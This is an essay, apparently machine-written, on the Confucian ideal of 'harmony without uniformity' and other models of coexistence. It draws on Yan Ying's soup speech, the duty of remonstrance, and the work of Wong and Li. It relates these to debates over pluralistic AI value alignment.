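# Harmony without uniformity and other non-Western models of ordered coexistence

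## Why look outside liberal thought for ways to handle conflicting values?

Harmony without uniformity is the Confucian ideal of a good order whose members adjust to one another while remaining different. It is one of several models from outside liberal political thought of how people with lasting differences can live under one order. The Ottoman Empire ruled for centuries through religious communities that ran some of their own affairs. Indian rulers, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy of North America and modern Singapore found other ways to keep different groups together. Historians and philosophers study these cases for their own sake. Some artificial intelligence researchers are also interested, because they build systems for people who disagree about how to live.

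### Whose values?

Value alignment is the task of making AI systems act in line with what people value, including the choice of whose values count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, splits the task into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values to encode. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values afterwards. Many systems learn by maximising a numerical reward, which suits a morality of maximising total happiness much better than a morality of rights that may not be overridden to increase that total. The engineers' choice of method may therefore favour some moral outlooks before anyone has discussed them.

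Developers cannot avoid the choice by letting a machine learn values from human behaviour, either. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly bad. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that this method implicitly assumes that the model should fit the average preference and that variation among people is noise. If half the raters think a grown child owes her parents obedience and half think she does not, the average is an opinion that perhaps nobody holds.

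Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. Building AI on the theory would then mean imposing it on those who remained unconvinced, and with a powerful technology that could become domination. So he focuses instead on finding a fair way to choose principles among people who will not agree on morality.

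### Is disagreement temporary?

Part of the alignment literature assumes that people who reasoned well enough, for long enough, would agree on one ethics, and so treats present moral disagreements as errors that better reasoning would remove. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls this convergence assumption the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and traces it through work such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition". Under that proposal, an AI would aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together.

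Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare the assumption of convergence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Geometers who replaced the postulate got other consistent geometries, one of which describes the surface of a sphere better than Euclid's does. Leibo and colleagues suggest that one can likewise drop convergence and construct an account of AI safety in which disagreement is permanent. The analogy shows at most that such an account is possible, but they also give several reasons to prefer it.

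Leibo and colleagues give an empirical reason, which is that some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. They also claim that societies can keep going without shared values. Legislators from opposed parties pass laws together because they follow the rules of the chamber, and a litigant may accept a ruling she thinks is wrong because she accepts the court's procedure. Other people comply out of self-interest or habit, or because the state forces them. Leibo and colleagues also warn of coercion, since anyone who imposes a single vision of the good has to discount the outlooks that do not fit it. They apply this argument even to the goal of preventing human extinction, where one would expect the widest agreement. To make that goal concrete, people have to decide which sacrifices are acceptable now and which parts of human life most need preserving,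 and they disagree about those questions too.

They therefore propose that designers stop asking "How do we align AI with human values?", which presupposes that there is one coherent set of values to discover. Designers would instead ask "How can we live together?" and treat disagreement as normal among the people AI systems serve.

The evidence does not support the strongest version of this argument, because nobody has watched people reason under ideal conditions, and disagreement under ordinary conditions cannot refute a claim about ideal ones. Leibo and colleagues also begin by refusing to assume convergence on any kind of question, even factual ones, but then distinguish disputes that better information may resolve from those that stem from incompatible worldviews. Their practical conclusion, however, needs much less than they claim, and Gabriel reaches a similar one while leaving open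 whether moral truth exists. If people will not agree within the working life of the systems that companies now deploy, designers have to plan for disagreement, whatever unlimited discussion might eventually produce. That weaker premise is hard to dispute, and it is enough to make the history of coexistence relevant.

### The usual answers

Political theorists have worked on living together without agreement for a long time, and three of their ideas come up most often.

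A modus vivendi is a settlement that parties keep because it serves each of them, without agreeing on values. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compared it to a treaty between rival states, which each side honours as long as breaking it would not benefit that side. His example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler had a duty to repress heresy, so either side would have ended toleration once it became dominant.

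Overlapping consensus is Rawls's term for agreement on political principles by people who each support them for their own moral reasons. A believer may defend religious liberty because her faith teaches toleration, and a secular liberal may defend it because he values autonomy. Rawls's test is whether a group would keep supporting the principle after becoming dominant, as a group that supports it on moral grounds will.

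Agonism is the view, associated with the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, that politics should keep conflict open between adversaries who accept each other's legitimacy. Mouffe argues that every consensus rests on power and leaves somebody out, so a democracy does better to give conflict an outlet than to seek a final rational agreement. Her adversaries still share a commitment to liberty and equality, but they fight over what those values mean.

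Rawls thought a modus vivendi inferior because it depends on luck and a balance of forces, but others are less sure. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, re-examines the account of self-interested reasoning that led Rawls to call such settlements inherently unstable. The British philosopher John Gray goes further and makes modus vivendi the whole aim of liberal politics. He argues that people can flourish in many ways of life and that reason cannot rank them, so politics should seek terms of peace among them. Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, finds this a better response to diversity than the standard defences of liberalism, but notes that if peace among ways of life is the test, a liberal state loses its privileged position over other kinds of regime. Anyone who accepts that test has a reason to examine political orders that were never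 liberal.

### Pluralism inside the machine

AI researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for approaches to value alignment that aim to serve differing values instead of one averaged set. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. Values can conflict when, for example, a user asks whether a grown daughter should give up her job to care for her father.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The ideal output for a question *x* is the set *W*(*x*) of all such answers, which a single response may combine. A response to the daughter's question would present the case for going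 home, the case for staying at work, and any defensible positions in between.

Under steerable pluralism, a model gives answers that follow from a chosen outlook, such as Confucian ethics or utilitarianism. A user who wants advice within her own tradition can get it.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers match a population's spread of views. If 70 per cent of a population would tell the daughter to go home, the model gives that answer in about seven runs out of ten. This is more useful for simulating a survey than for advising a daughter. Sorensen and colleagues also report evidence from their own experiments and other work that standard alignment training may reduce this kind of pluralism.

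*Positive Alignment* (2026) and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) both still describe the field in these terms, and the second gives the usual motive, which is that one-size-fits-all training lets the preferences of dominant groups suppress minority views. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) objects that varied outputs are not enough, because the point of pluralism is to keep real conflicts of value visible while people deliberate. According to *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), the task gets harder once AI systems do more than answer isolated prompts. An agent that signs a contract or allocates a hospital bed has to take one action and cannot present a range of reasonable answers.

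Better engineering also will not settle who has the authority to decide which answers count as reasonable, which outlooks a user may not choose (Sorensen and colleagues mention hate speech), and which population a general chatbot should mirror. That is a question about institutions, and the three forms only describe how a model should answer. Voting is an obvious way to decide, but *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that setting targets democratically runs into impossibility results like Kenneth Arrow's. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into one group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

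### Further afield

The usual precedents for handling conflicting values come from a few societies. Rawls traced the conditions behind his theory to Europe's Wars of Religion and assumed citizens with three centuries of democratic thought and constitutional practice behind them. Gray looks back to Hobbes and Hume. AI ethics has a similar slant. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI principles, in which Jobin and colleagues found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. The AI researcher Tan Zhi Xuan and the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong have each called for more use of non-Western philosophy. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the AI systems they use and several centres of authority to share control. They close by urging their field to learn from how multicultural groups live together, but they do not work through a historical case.

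Non-Western cases matter because they start from different assumptions. The liberal theories that Gabriel borrows assume that people are free and equal. Ottoman rulers did not, and their law ranked Muslims above Christians and Jews, yet these communities lived under one government for centuries. The Confucian texts on harmony describe a whole whose parts correct one another, with no founding agreement among individuals. Comparing such cases with liberal ones can help show which liberal assumptions coexistence needs, and what people lost where rulers did without them.

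"Non-Western" is a loose label that can easily mislead. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels contrasts a Silicon Valley that prizes the sovereign individual with a China whose values grow out of Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist ideas of interdependence. He concedes that the contrast risks "reductive essentialism", and his own examples show why. His evidence for Chinese values is a regulator's demand that AI-generated content embody "core socialist values", which is a party-state's policy rather than a Confucian text. He also quotes a French AI entrepreneur on how French and American values differ, so Western values aren't uniform either.

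The label also covers ideals, imperial practices and treaties, which need different tests, so a judgment about one tells us little about the others. Harmony in the Confucian classics is an ideal. Readers can ask whether it is coherent and what it would demand of people, but a record of past conflicts cannot refute it. Ottoman rule through religious communities was an imperial practice, so the evidence is what officials and subjects did, such as who paid which tax, which court heard a divorce, and what happened to converts. The test for a treaty between nations is whether both sides understood the terms in the same way and kept them.

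To make such unlike things comparable, it helps to put the same four questions to each arrangement:

- Who sets the common rules, the rules that bind every group whatever each decides for itself?
- Which unit governs itself: a religious community, a nation, a village, a family?
- Can an individual leave a community or its jurisdiction at a bearable cost? Political theorists call this exit.
- Who judges disputes between groups?

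An example from Leibo and colleagues shows how much depends on the answers. A religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Whether he may refuse depends on the common rules, including whether they treat a shop as part of the self-governing religious community or as part of the market that everyone shares. If his daughter comes to disagree with the congregation, her position depends on what she would lose by leaving. She might face only an awkward conversation, or she might lose her family, her inheritance and her job in the bakery. When the couple sue, much depends on whether the judge is accountable to the baker's community, to theirs, or to a public that includes both.

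## What does "harmony, not sameness" mean in the Confucian texts?

The phrase "harmony, not sameness" comes from a twelve-character saying of Confucius (551–479 BC). It appears without explanation as passage 13.23 of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings and short conversations that his followers put together after his death. In rough translation, the exemplary person harmonises but does not conform, while the small person conforms but does not harmonise.

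In the Confucian texts, harmony (*he*, 和) means a good whole made from different elements that adjust to and correct one another. Confucius contrasts it with sameness (*tong*, 同), or agreement by conformity. Early writers often used *he* to describe sounds. In book 7 of the Analects, Confucius hears someone sing well, asks for the song again and then joins in, and the verb for joining in is *he*. Chenyang Li (2020), in *Active Harmony, Passive Harmony, Freedom, and Domination*, observes that people in the contemporary West often take harmony to mean accord and uniformity, which is closer to what Confucius meant by *tong*.

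"Exemplary person" translates *junzi*. Charles Muller explains in a note to his translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (1995), that the term originally meant the son of a prince and that Confucius gave it a special meaning, mostly using it for a person of good character. *Xiaoren*, the "small person", likewise once meant a commoner and came to mean someone petty. In 4.16, the exemplary person has his mind on virtue and the small person has his on gain. That suggests why the small person conforms, since agreeing with powerful people usually brings gain. The exemplary person can accept being less popular. In 13.24, a student asks about a man whom everybody at home likes, and Confucius answers that it would be better if the good people liked him and the bad ones hated him.

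### Soup and music

The fullest explanation of the contrast is a speech by Yan Ying, a minister of the state of Qi in what is now Shandong. It appears in the *Zuozhuan*, a long narrative history transmitted as a commentary on the chronicle of the neighbouring state of Lu. The speech is set in 522 BC (the twentieth year of Duke Zhao of Lu), when Confucius was about thirty. The Chinese Text Project dates the work to between 468 and 300 BC, so whoever wrote the speech down did so at least two generations later and probably shaped it. It is better evidence of what later writers thought a good minister should say than of what Yan Ying said.

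Frog in Well's *Mixing water with water* (2013) prints the Chinese text with David Schaberg's translation. The translation starts after a hunt, which the Chinese text includes. During the hunt, the Duke of Qi signalled with a bow to summon a gamekeeper, and had him arrested when he did not come. The man explained that earlier dukes had used a flag to call high officers, a bow to call lower ones and a leather cap to call gamekeepers. He had seen no leather cap, so he had not dared to approach. The duke let him go. After the hunt, a favourite courtier, Liangqiu Ju, drove up, and the duke remarked that only Ju was in harmony with him. Yan Ying replied that Ju was merely the same as the duke. The duke asked whether there was a difference.

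Yan Ying began his answer by comparing harmony to soup. A cook stewing fish and meat needs water, fire, salt, sour plums and other seasonings. He blends them by taste, adding what is lacking and weakening whatever is too strong. Several of these would be unpleasant alone, and some work against each other. Salt is useful here because the fish is bland, but it would ruin a dish that was already salty.

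He then said that the same is true of a ruler and a minister. When the ruler approves of something that is partly wrong, the minister points out what is wrong, so as to perfect what is right in the plan. When the ruler rejects something that is partly right, the minister points out what is right, so as to remove what is wrong in the rejection. The second task may be more dangerous than the first, because the minister must speak up for something the ruler has already turned against.

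Music was his second comparison. He listed its materials in a series from one to nine, beginning with one breath and two forms and ending with nine songs, and then named ten pairs of complementary opposites, such as fast and slow, sorrowful and joyous, hard and soft. Music fits the political case better than soup in one respect, because a listener can still hear the separate instruments, whereas an ingredient such as plum is hard to pick out of a soup after an hour of boiling.

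Ju fails by both comparisons because he approves whatever the duke approves and rejects whatever the duke rejects. Yan Ying compared this to seasoning water with more water, which nobody would want to eat, and to zithers that all play a single note.

Schaberg translates what Ju does as "identity", while Yuri Pines, whose version appears in Frog in Well's *Like mixing water with water* (2009), translates it as "conformity". Pines's word describes the fault better, because Ju may well have had different opinions from the duke but copies his verdicts. Confucians did not object to all agreement. Mencius, the most influential early follower of Confucius, praised the legendary king Shun for being ready to be the same (*tong*) as others, because Shun would give up his own view when somebody else had a better one. Ju, by contrast, agrees with the duke because of his rank.

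Yan Ying recommended these objections at court partly to prevent argument elsewhere. If ministers correct the ruler, he said, government becomes even and the people have no wish to contend. He quoted an old ode in which people approach a well-blended soup in silence and without strife. Defenders of agonism, by contrast, want conflict to stay open among citizens.

### The duty to object

Early Confucians considered it part of a minister's job to correct his ruler, a practice called *jian* in Chinese and usually translated as "remonstrance". When a student asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to stand up to him (Analects 14.22). In 13.15 a duke asks whether a single saying could ruin a state. Confucius answers with a ruler's saying that his only pleasure in his position is that nobody contradicts him. Confucius thinks this does no harm if what the ruler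 says is good, but comes close to ruining the state if it is bad and still nobody contradicts him.

A later collection of stories about Yan Ying shows the duty in practice. The Chinese Text Project's *Outer Chapters* contains part of the collection, and many of the titles there end with "Yanzi remonstrates" (Yanzi means "Master Yan"). One of the stories also appears in the Zuozhuan, just before the hunt. The duke had been ill for a long time. Ju and another courtier, Yi Kuan, told him that he had served the gods more generously than his predecessors, so the fault must lie with the priests who prayed on his behalf. They said he should execute two of them. The duke liked the idea and mentioned it to Yan Ying.

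Yan Ying answered that priests can pray honestly only for a ruler who governs well. When they pray for a bad ruler, they must either list his crimes or lie, and the gods will reward neither. He said that the duke's officials kept the people away from the timber, reeds, firewood and salt, that border posts took heavy tolls, and that palace favourites seized goods in the markets. A great many people were cursing the duke, and Yan Ying asked how the prayers of a few priests could outweigh their curses. The duke told his officials to remove the barriers, reduce the levies and cancel debts. According to the story, he then recovered.

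Ju conforms by working out what the duke would like to hear, which is that someone else is to blame, and making a proposal to suit before the duke has expressed a view. A ruler who tried to detect conformity by counting how often a courtier agreed with him would miss this.

Another story in the collection explains how a court fills up with such people. The duke, drunk, asks Yan Ying to set aside the rites (*li*), the rules of proper conduct that regulated court life, and Yan Ying refuses. The duke then blames his attendants for leading him astray and offers to have them killed. Yan Ying asks what crime they have committed, and says that if a ruler neglects the rites, those who value them will leave and those who do not will come. Executing the attendants would therefore change nothing, because the duke's own conduct would attract more people like them.

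These stories are too neat to be good history, because the duke nearly always gives way. The soup speech shows how a text could become neater. In the Zuozhuan, the duke doesn't reply and the scene moves on to wine, while in the story collection he answers "Well spoken." Confucians knew that remonstrance could get a minister killed. Analects 18.1 mentions Bi Gan, who died for remonstrating with the last king of the Shang dynasty. Confucians made objecting a duty, but in these texts the minister has no protection if the ruler takes it badly.

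### Why sameness is barren

A second speech, from the *Guoyu*, or *Discourses of the States*, a collection of speeches arranged by state, argues for difference on other grounds. Duke Huan of Zheng asks Shi Bo, the grand scribe of the Zhou court, whether the royal house will fall. Shi Bo fears that it will, because the king has sent away his clear-sighted advisers and prefers people who follow him in everything. China Youth Daily's *Harmony Begets New Things* (2025) places Shi Bo at the end of the Western Zhou, which ended in 771 BC, so his conversation would predate Yan Ying's by about two and a half centuries. But the *Guoyu* was compiled long after the events it describes, by people who knew that the dynasty had lost its capital, so nobody can be sure that Shi Bo's argument is the older one.

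Shi Bo claims that harmony produces things and that sameness does not continue. He defines harmony as balancing one thing with something different. If one adds like to like, there is only more of the same thing, and nothing is left when it runs out. A single sound is not worth hearing, a single colour makes no pattern, and a single flavour satisfies nobody. The early kings therefore mixed earth with metal, wood, water and fire to make the many things that people use. They also took wives from other clans, looked for wealth in every region and chose ministers who would remonstrate with them.

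Shi Bo meant barrenness almost literally in the case of marriage. The Zuozhuan elsewhere records a belief that couples who share a surname have few children. Trade works because one region has salt and another has timber, and remonstrating ministers help because they notice errors that the king has missed. Shi Bo treats all of these as instances of one law, though they work for different reasons, and the law is too broad. An archer wants his arrows as alike as possible, and some differences are no help, since sand differs from soup but does not improve it. Shi Bo does not explain how to tell productive differences from useless ones, and the kings in his examples already choose well when they decide what to combine.

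Yan Ying is mainly concerned with correction, in which a different element stops an existing thing from going wrong. Shi Bo's speech still adds a concern with production, in which different elements make something new. In both speeches the elements have to remain different in some respect, because a seasoning that tasted like the fish could not correct the fish. The elements also limit one another, and the whole has qualities that none of them has alone. Since the right amount of each depends on all the others, a change in one calls for a change elsewhere, as when a cook with a fattier fish has to use more plum.

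### One plan, two ministers

Suppose a duke wants to fill a granary after a poor harvest, in case the next harvest fails too, and plans to do it by doubling this autumn's grain levy. The granary is a good idea, but doubling the levy is a mistake because the farmers will have to hand over their seed grain, and their fields will be empty in spring.

The duke learns nothing from asking a conforming minister. The minister praises the whole plan, so the duke builds the granary, collects the levy and causes the famine he wanted to prevent. The duke might instead hear before the collection starts that the farmers are angry, lose his temper and cancel everything. The minister would then praise the cancellation, and Qi would keep its seed grain but have no reserve if the harvest failed.

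A harmonising minister supports the granary but objects to the levy, and he presents the objection as a way to make the granary succeed. He might suggest filling it over several years, or from the duke's own stores. If the duke has already cancelled the plan in a temper, the minister agrees that the levy was a mistake but defends the granary. Either way, he steers the duke towards a granary without a ruinous levy, so the outcome depends more on the plan's merits and less on the duke's mood.

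A minister who always contradicted the duke would therefore be no more useful than Ju. The duke could predict his answer without asking, and the minister would oppose the granary as firmly as the levy. Yan Ying's minister has to judge each part separately.

One of the stories about Yan Ying comes close to the second half of this example. The duke sees the body of someone who has starved to death by the road and exclaims that he has no virtue. Yan Ying disagrees. He says the duke's virtue is obvious, since it reaches his concubines, his terraces and even his geese and ducks, which eat beans and grain. The duke need only extend the same care to the common people. Yan Ying is being sarcastic, but he is also doing what the soup speech recommends. The duke has condemned himself entirely, which would change nothing, and Yan Ying identifies the part of his conduct that is worth keeping and extending.

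The granary example makes things easy in one respect, because I have stipulated which part is faulty.

In a real court, the duke and the minister may disagree about that. Yan Ying assumes the minister can tell and offers no method for deciding between them.

### Harmony as an activity

Li, whose account is one of the most developed in English, treats harmony as something that people keep doing and denies that it is ever a final state. He calls the Confucian kind "active harmony" and gives it five characteristics:

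- The parties differ from one another.
- Their differences create tension.
- The tension limits what each can do and pushes them to coordinate, so that they make allowances for one another.
- Through coordination the parties change, and conflict gives way to conditions in which each can flourish.
- Harmony needs continual renewal, and it comes in degrees.

Li's example is a marriage in which each partner takes a fair share of the work and the benefits, and both keep adjusting to each other. If a child arrives or one of them falls ill, the old division is no longer fair, and they have to work out a new one. Likewise, a minister who has corrected one of the duke's plans has not finished, because the duke will make others.

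On this view, some disharmony is legitimate. Li says a revolution for its own sake is pure disharmony, but a revolution that replaces a decayed harmony with a new one is progress. A quiet country may also fail his test, because he thinks domination is often disguised as harmony. He distinguishes harmony from domination by equity, which means that each party gets its due after balanced consideration of everyone involved. Equity need not be equality, and what is due varies with circumstances. Li admits that working out what each party is due is among the hardest problems for social harmony. Applying his test to an actual government therefore requires a further account of fairness.

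Li contrasts active harmony with passive harmony, in which the parties leave one another alone, without hostility but without much benefit. He finds the passive kind in Laozi, the legendary founder of Daoism, who imagined neighbouring countries whose people could hear each other's roosters and dogs but never visited. Li regards this as a minimal form of harmony, and often the first step out of a war. It requires more than a modus vivendi, since enemies can keep a truce while hating each other.

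Li draws his five characteristics from several classics, including the *Yijing* (Book of Changes) and the *Xunzi*, because Confucius and Mencius did not elaborate on harmony. The soup speech clearly supports difference and mutual adjustment, but it offers less support for the idea that the parties themselves change and flourish, because a fish does not flourish in a stew.

### Who is the cook?

Yan Ying compares harmony to a soup but does not say who the cook is in politics. If it is the ruler, harmony is a skill of government, and he collects people with different talents and blends them for his own purposes. But the minister makes up for what is lacking and restrains what is excessive, so perhaps the minister is the cook and harmony is a check on the ruler. Li denies that harmony presupposes a "first mover" who fixes the order in advance, so his reading fits a group of singers adjusting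 to one another better than a cook making soup.

In Yan Ying's soup analogy, the ingredients do not choose whether they go into the pot or how much of each is used. Yan Ying also assumes a shared standard of taste. The cook and the diner agree on what tastes good. Similarly, the minister and the duke both want Qi to prosper, so they can treat their disagreement as a question about which plan would work.

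Of the four features in question (common rules, self-government, exit and judges), only self-government is missing here. The common rules are the rites, which the duke inherited and could not simply invent, and even a gamekeeper could appeal to them. The duke judges disputes, including those about his own conduct. Officials can leave for another court, and Yan Ying warned that the better ones would. No group governs itself, because the speech concerns individual ministers who serve one ruler and does not discuss rival faiths or communities.

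Extending the ideal to such groups therefore takes an argument that Yan Ying never made. The philosopher David B. Wong attempts one in *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement* (2020), which asks whether harmony is viable among people with different ideals of the good and moral life. A passage in book 15 of the Analects poses some difficulty for him, since Confucius advises there against making plans with people who follow a different Way. The Catholics and Protestants in Rawls's example followed different ways, and neither side would have accepted a role as a complement to the other.

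## Does Confucian harmony leave room for lasting disagreement?

Wong thinks Confucian harmony leaves room for lasting disagreement. He relies on a saying that tends to get less attention than Confucius's advice about different Ways. In Analects 9.30, Confucius remarks that people who can study together may not be able to follow the Way together. People who follow it together may not be able to take a stand together, and people who take a stand together may not weigh things together. The word for weighing, *quan* (權), also means the weight on a pair of scales. In *Soup, Harmony, and Disagreement*, Wong takes the saying to mean that people who follow the same Way will still differ over how much each consideration counts.

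People can disagree without anyone being stupid or selfish. Wong (2024), in *Further Reflections on Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, compares this point to Rawls's "burdens of judgment". People cannot fully realise all their values at once, so they have to restrict some for the sake of others, and reasonable people with different experiences of life will choose differently which to restrict and how far.

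The saying has another reading, which supports Wong's view less. The Chinese can mean that a companion is "not yet" able to weigh things, and Zhu Xi (1130–1200), the most influential of the later commentators, took the saying to describe stages of attainment, with weighing as the highest. On this reading, a companion who weighs things differently may simply be less advanced. On either reading, the people who weigh things together already share a Way, so the saying supports disagreement among Confucians much better than disagreement between Confucians and everyone else.

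### Shared understanding and accommodation

Wong divides harmony into shared understanding and accommodation. Shared understanding includes agreement on values, though perhaps only on broad ones such as dignity or equality, which people then apply in conflicting ways. Accommodation means keeping a constructive relationship with people one still disagrees with.

Suppose that the daughter who is wondering whether to leave her job and care for her father has a brother who thinks she should. Both believe that parents deserve care and that her work matters. They can enlarge this shared understanding by finding out why they disagree, since he may not know how hard it would be for her to find another job at fifty. But they may talk for months and still disagree, and then they need accommodation, which Wong breaks down into three parts:

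- Openness: the brother is prepared to find that his idea of a good child was too narrow, and to learn something from the way his sister lives.
- Restraint: he acts on his own view in ways that limit the damage to their relationship. He might move in with their father himself, without telling the relatives that she has failed in her duty.
- Compromise: he sometimes accepts less than he thinks right, such as a paid carer and regular visits, because he wants to keep his sister.

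Wong calls accommodation a second-order value because it concerns how people should behave when their first-order values, such as duty to parents, lead them to disagree. He argues that every adequate morality needs it because moral disagreement is everywhere, and people who broke off relations whenever they met it could not cooperate.

This is a good argument for valuing accommodation, but it leaves open how much to accommodate. Wong asks for a willingness to compromise "at least sometimes", and says that which parts of accommodation apply depends on the problem and its context. He gives no rule for when a compromise would be a betrayal. He would probably reply that nobody has such a rule, and that people who claim to have one are usually ignoring the details of the case.

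### Shun's marriage

Wong's example from the classics is the legendary king Shun, whose parents hated him. When the ruler Yao offered Shun his two daughters in marriage, custom required Shun to inform his parents first. They would have forbidden the match, so he married without telling them. Their hatred continued after the wedding, and they once sent him up to repair a granary and took away the ladder. His father then set the building on fire.

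A student asks Mencius how Shun, a son famous for his devotion, could marry without telling his parents. Mencius answers that marriage is the greatest of human relationships, and that Shun would have come to resent his parents if he had given it up because of them. Elsewhere Mencius adds that leaving no descendants is the worst way to fail one's parents, so a good person considers what Shun did equivalent to telling them.

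Shun breaks the rule about informing parents to protect its purpose, a good relationship between parents and son. Confucians distinguish the standard norm (*jing*) from the discretion (*quan*, which also means "weighing") that an unusual case requires. Wong connects both with *yi*, or rightness, which he explains as appropriateness to the circumstances. Shun's solution fits his own circumstances, so it doesn't justify the same choice by a son with kinder parents.

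In the story, a relationship survives a disagreement that nobody resolves. But Shun manages this by concealment, and he does all the accommodating himself. Mencius also defends him by appealing to filial duty and descendants, which Shun's parents were supposed to value too. The case is therefore more like that of the brother and sister than that of two religions.

### When agreed values conflict

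In *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism*, Wong (2025) applies the same ideas to ethics across cultures. He criticises attempts to base cosmopolitanism, the view that all human beings are equal citizens of one world, on an overlapping consensus. His main targets are the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who both hope that people with different religions and philosophies can endorse a common core, each for their own reasons.

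Appiah's core is a "moral minimum" of basic human rights, including protection from unwarranted contempt and the freedom to express and share ideas. If a newspaper is about to print a cartoon mocking a religion, the editor and the offended believers may both accept everything on Appiah's list but rank these two rights in opposite orders. Appiah admits that people who share values can weigh them differently, and Wong asks how useful the minimum can then be in practice. Nussbaum faces a similar difficulty when a nation's right to govern itself conflicts with the dignity of individuals inside it, and she accepts that some such conflicts have no determinate answer.

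Wong thinks that resolving the difficulty with a stricter universal ethics, one that ranks the values once and for all, would commit its defenders to something like Plato's Forms, perfect standards that exist independently of anybody's judgment. He instead offers a toolkit of rightness as appropriateness, accommodation, and a humility that he takes mainly from the *Zhuangzi*, an early Daoist classic. In one of its stories, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The local lord honours it with the wine, meat and court music that he would enjoy himself, without asking what a bird needs, and the terrified bird dies within three days.

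Wong's criticism works better against Appiah and Nussbaum than against Rawls. Rawls expected citizens to go on disagreeing about how to rank their values, and within a state they have a legislature and courts to settle the matter for the time being. A worldwide consensus on human rights has no comparable institutions. Neither does the toolkit, and the newspaper has to decide by tomorrow morning whether to print the cartoon. Wong's own account of harmony also begins with agreement on broad values. He describes his approach as different from overlapping consensus but "not necessarily incompatible" with it, which seems right, since accommodation is a way for people to treat each other when the consensus no longer settles their disagreements.

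### Rivals who preferred sameness

Other schools in early China doubted that difference was worth keeping. The followers of Mozi, a critic of Confucianism who lived in the fifth century BC, defended *tong*. In the chapters of the *Mozi* on "conforming upward", they describe life before government, when every person had a private standard of right and condemned everyone else's. Families split, and people let spare goods rot rather than share them. Their remedy was to make the worthiest person ruler. Everyone would then adopt their superiors' judgments of right and wrong, up to the ruler, who would conform to Heaven.

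This Mohist doctrine is more serious than the flattery of Liangqiu Ju, the Duke of Qi's courtier. Mohists told subordinates to remonstrate with a superior who made a mistake, and they judged policies by whether everybody benefited. They also noticed that in Yan Ying's soup analogy, salt and plum can improve the dish because one cook decides how it should taste. They were worried about what happens when ten cooks share the pot and disagree about the taste.

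Legalists thought that rulers should secure order through law, reward and punishment, whatever people believed about virtue. Their best-known writer, Han Feizi (died 233 BC), observed that the Confucians had split into eight factions and the Mohists into three, each claiming to hold its founder's true teaching. Cheang and Ho (2026), in *Beyond Confucian Perfectionism and Democracy*, quote him to show that people who revere the same teacher can still disagree about what he taught. Han Feizi himself concluded that a ruler who patronises contradictory doctrines will get disorder, just as ice and glowing coals do not last long in the same vessel. In a well-run state, he thought, laws would replace books and officials would replace teachers. The state of Qin, which governed on Legalist lines, had conquered its rivals by 221 BC, and in 213 BC its government ordered the burning of privately held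 copies of Confucian classics.

Qin collapsed within a few years of the book burning, which is evidence against command as a way to create lasting order. The Mohist worry is harder to dismiss. If people will keep weighing things differently, somebody has to decide when the discussion stops, and the early texts on harmony leave that decision to the ruler.

### What official Confucianism did with harmony

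Confucians later held power themselves, and their record is an obvious objection to Wong, because institutional Confucianism looks much closer to *tong* than to *he*. Emperors of the Han dynasty (202 BC–AD 220) favoured Confucian learning over its rivals. In 1313 the Yuan court made Zhu Xi's commentaries the standard for the civil service examinations, and they largely kept that position until the Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905. For nearly six centuries, candidates who interpreted the classics differently from Zhu Xi had good reason to hide it.

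Wong replies that official Confucianism was a fusion with Legalism, so its pressure towards sameness does not show what harmony requires. The *Book of Han*, the dynasty's official history, gives him some support. In its account, the heir of Emperor Xuan (ruled 74–48 BC) complained about harsh punishments and asked his father to employ more Confucians. The emperor answered angrily that the Han had always mixed the methods of the ancient kings with those of the hegemons, who ruled by force, and that he saw no reason to rely on moral teaching alone.

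But some of the intolerance came from Confucians. Mencius, who lived before Confucians governed an empire, said that the doctrines of Mozi and the individualist Yang Zhu left people without father or ruler, like beasts, and he made it his mission to stop them through argument. Xunzi, who by tradition taught Han Feizi, thought that a wise ruler should also use punishments to prohibit deviant doctrines. The *Xunzi* is one of the texts from which Chenyang Li reconstructs active harmony, so a defender of harmony has to choose among Confucian ideas as well as separate them from Legalist ones.

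Wong's reply therefore shows that one can value harmony without wanting conformity, but not that the ideal is enough to stop a ruler from demanding conformity. A minister had a duty to object but no protection when he did, so a ruler could ignore that duty and still use Confucian language.

### Hierarchy and domination

The classical examples also place one person above another, so a critic may suspect that harmony is only a euphemism for deference. Li responds by distinguishing hierarchy from domination. He says that one party dominates another by controlling it through force or the threat, even unspoken, of unwelcome consequences. The duke in the soup story does not order Ju to agree with him, but both men know who has the power. Li calls this "soft domination". Ju may even be less free than a mountain farmer whom the court hardly notices.

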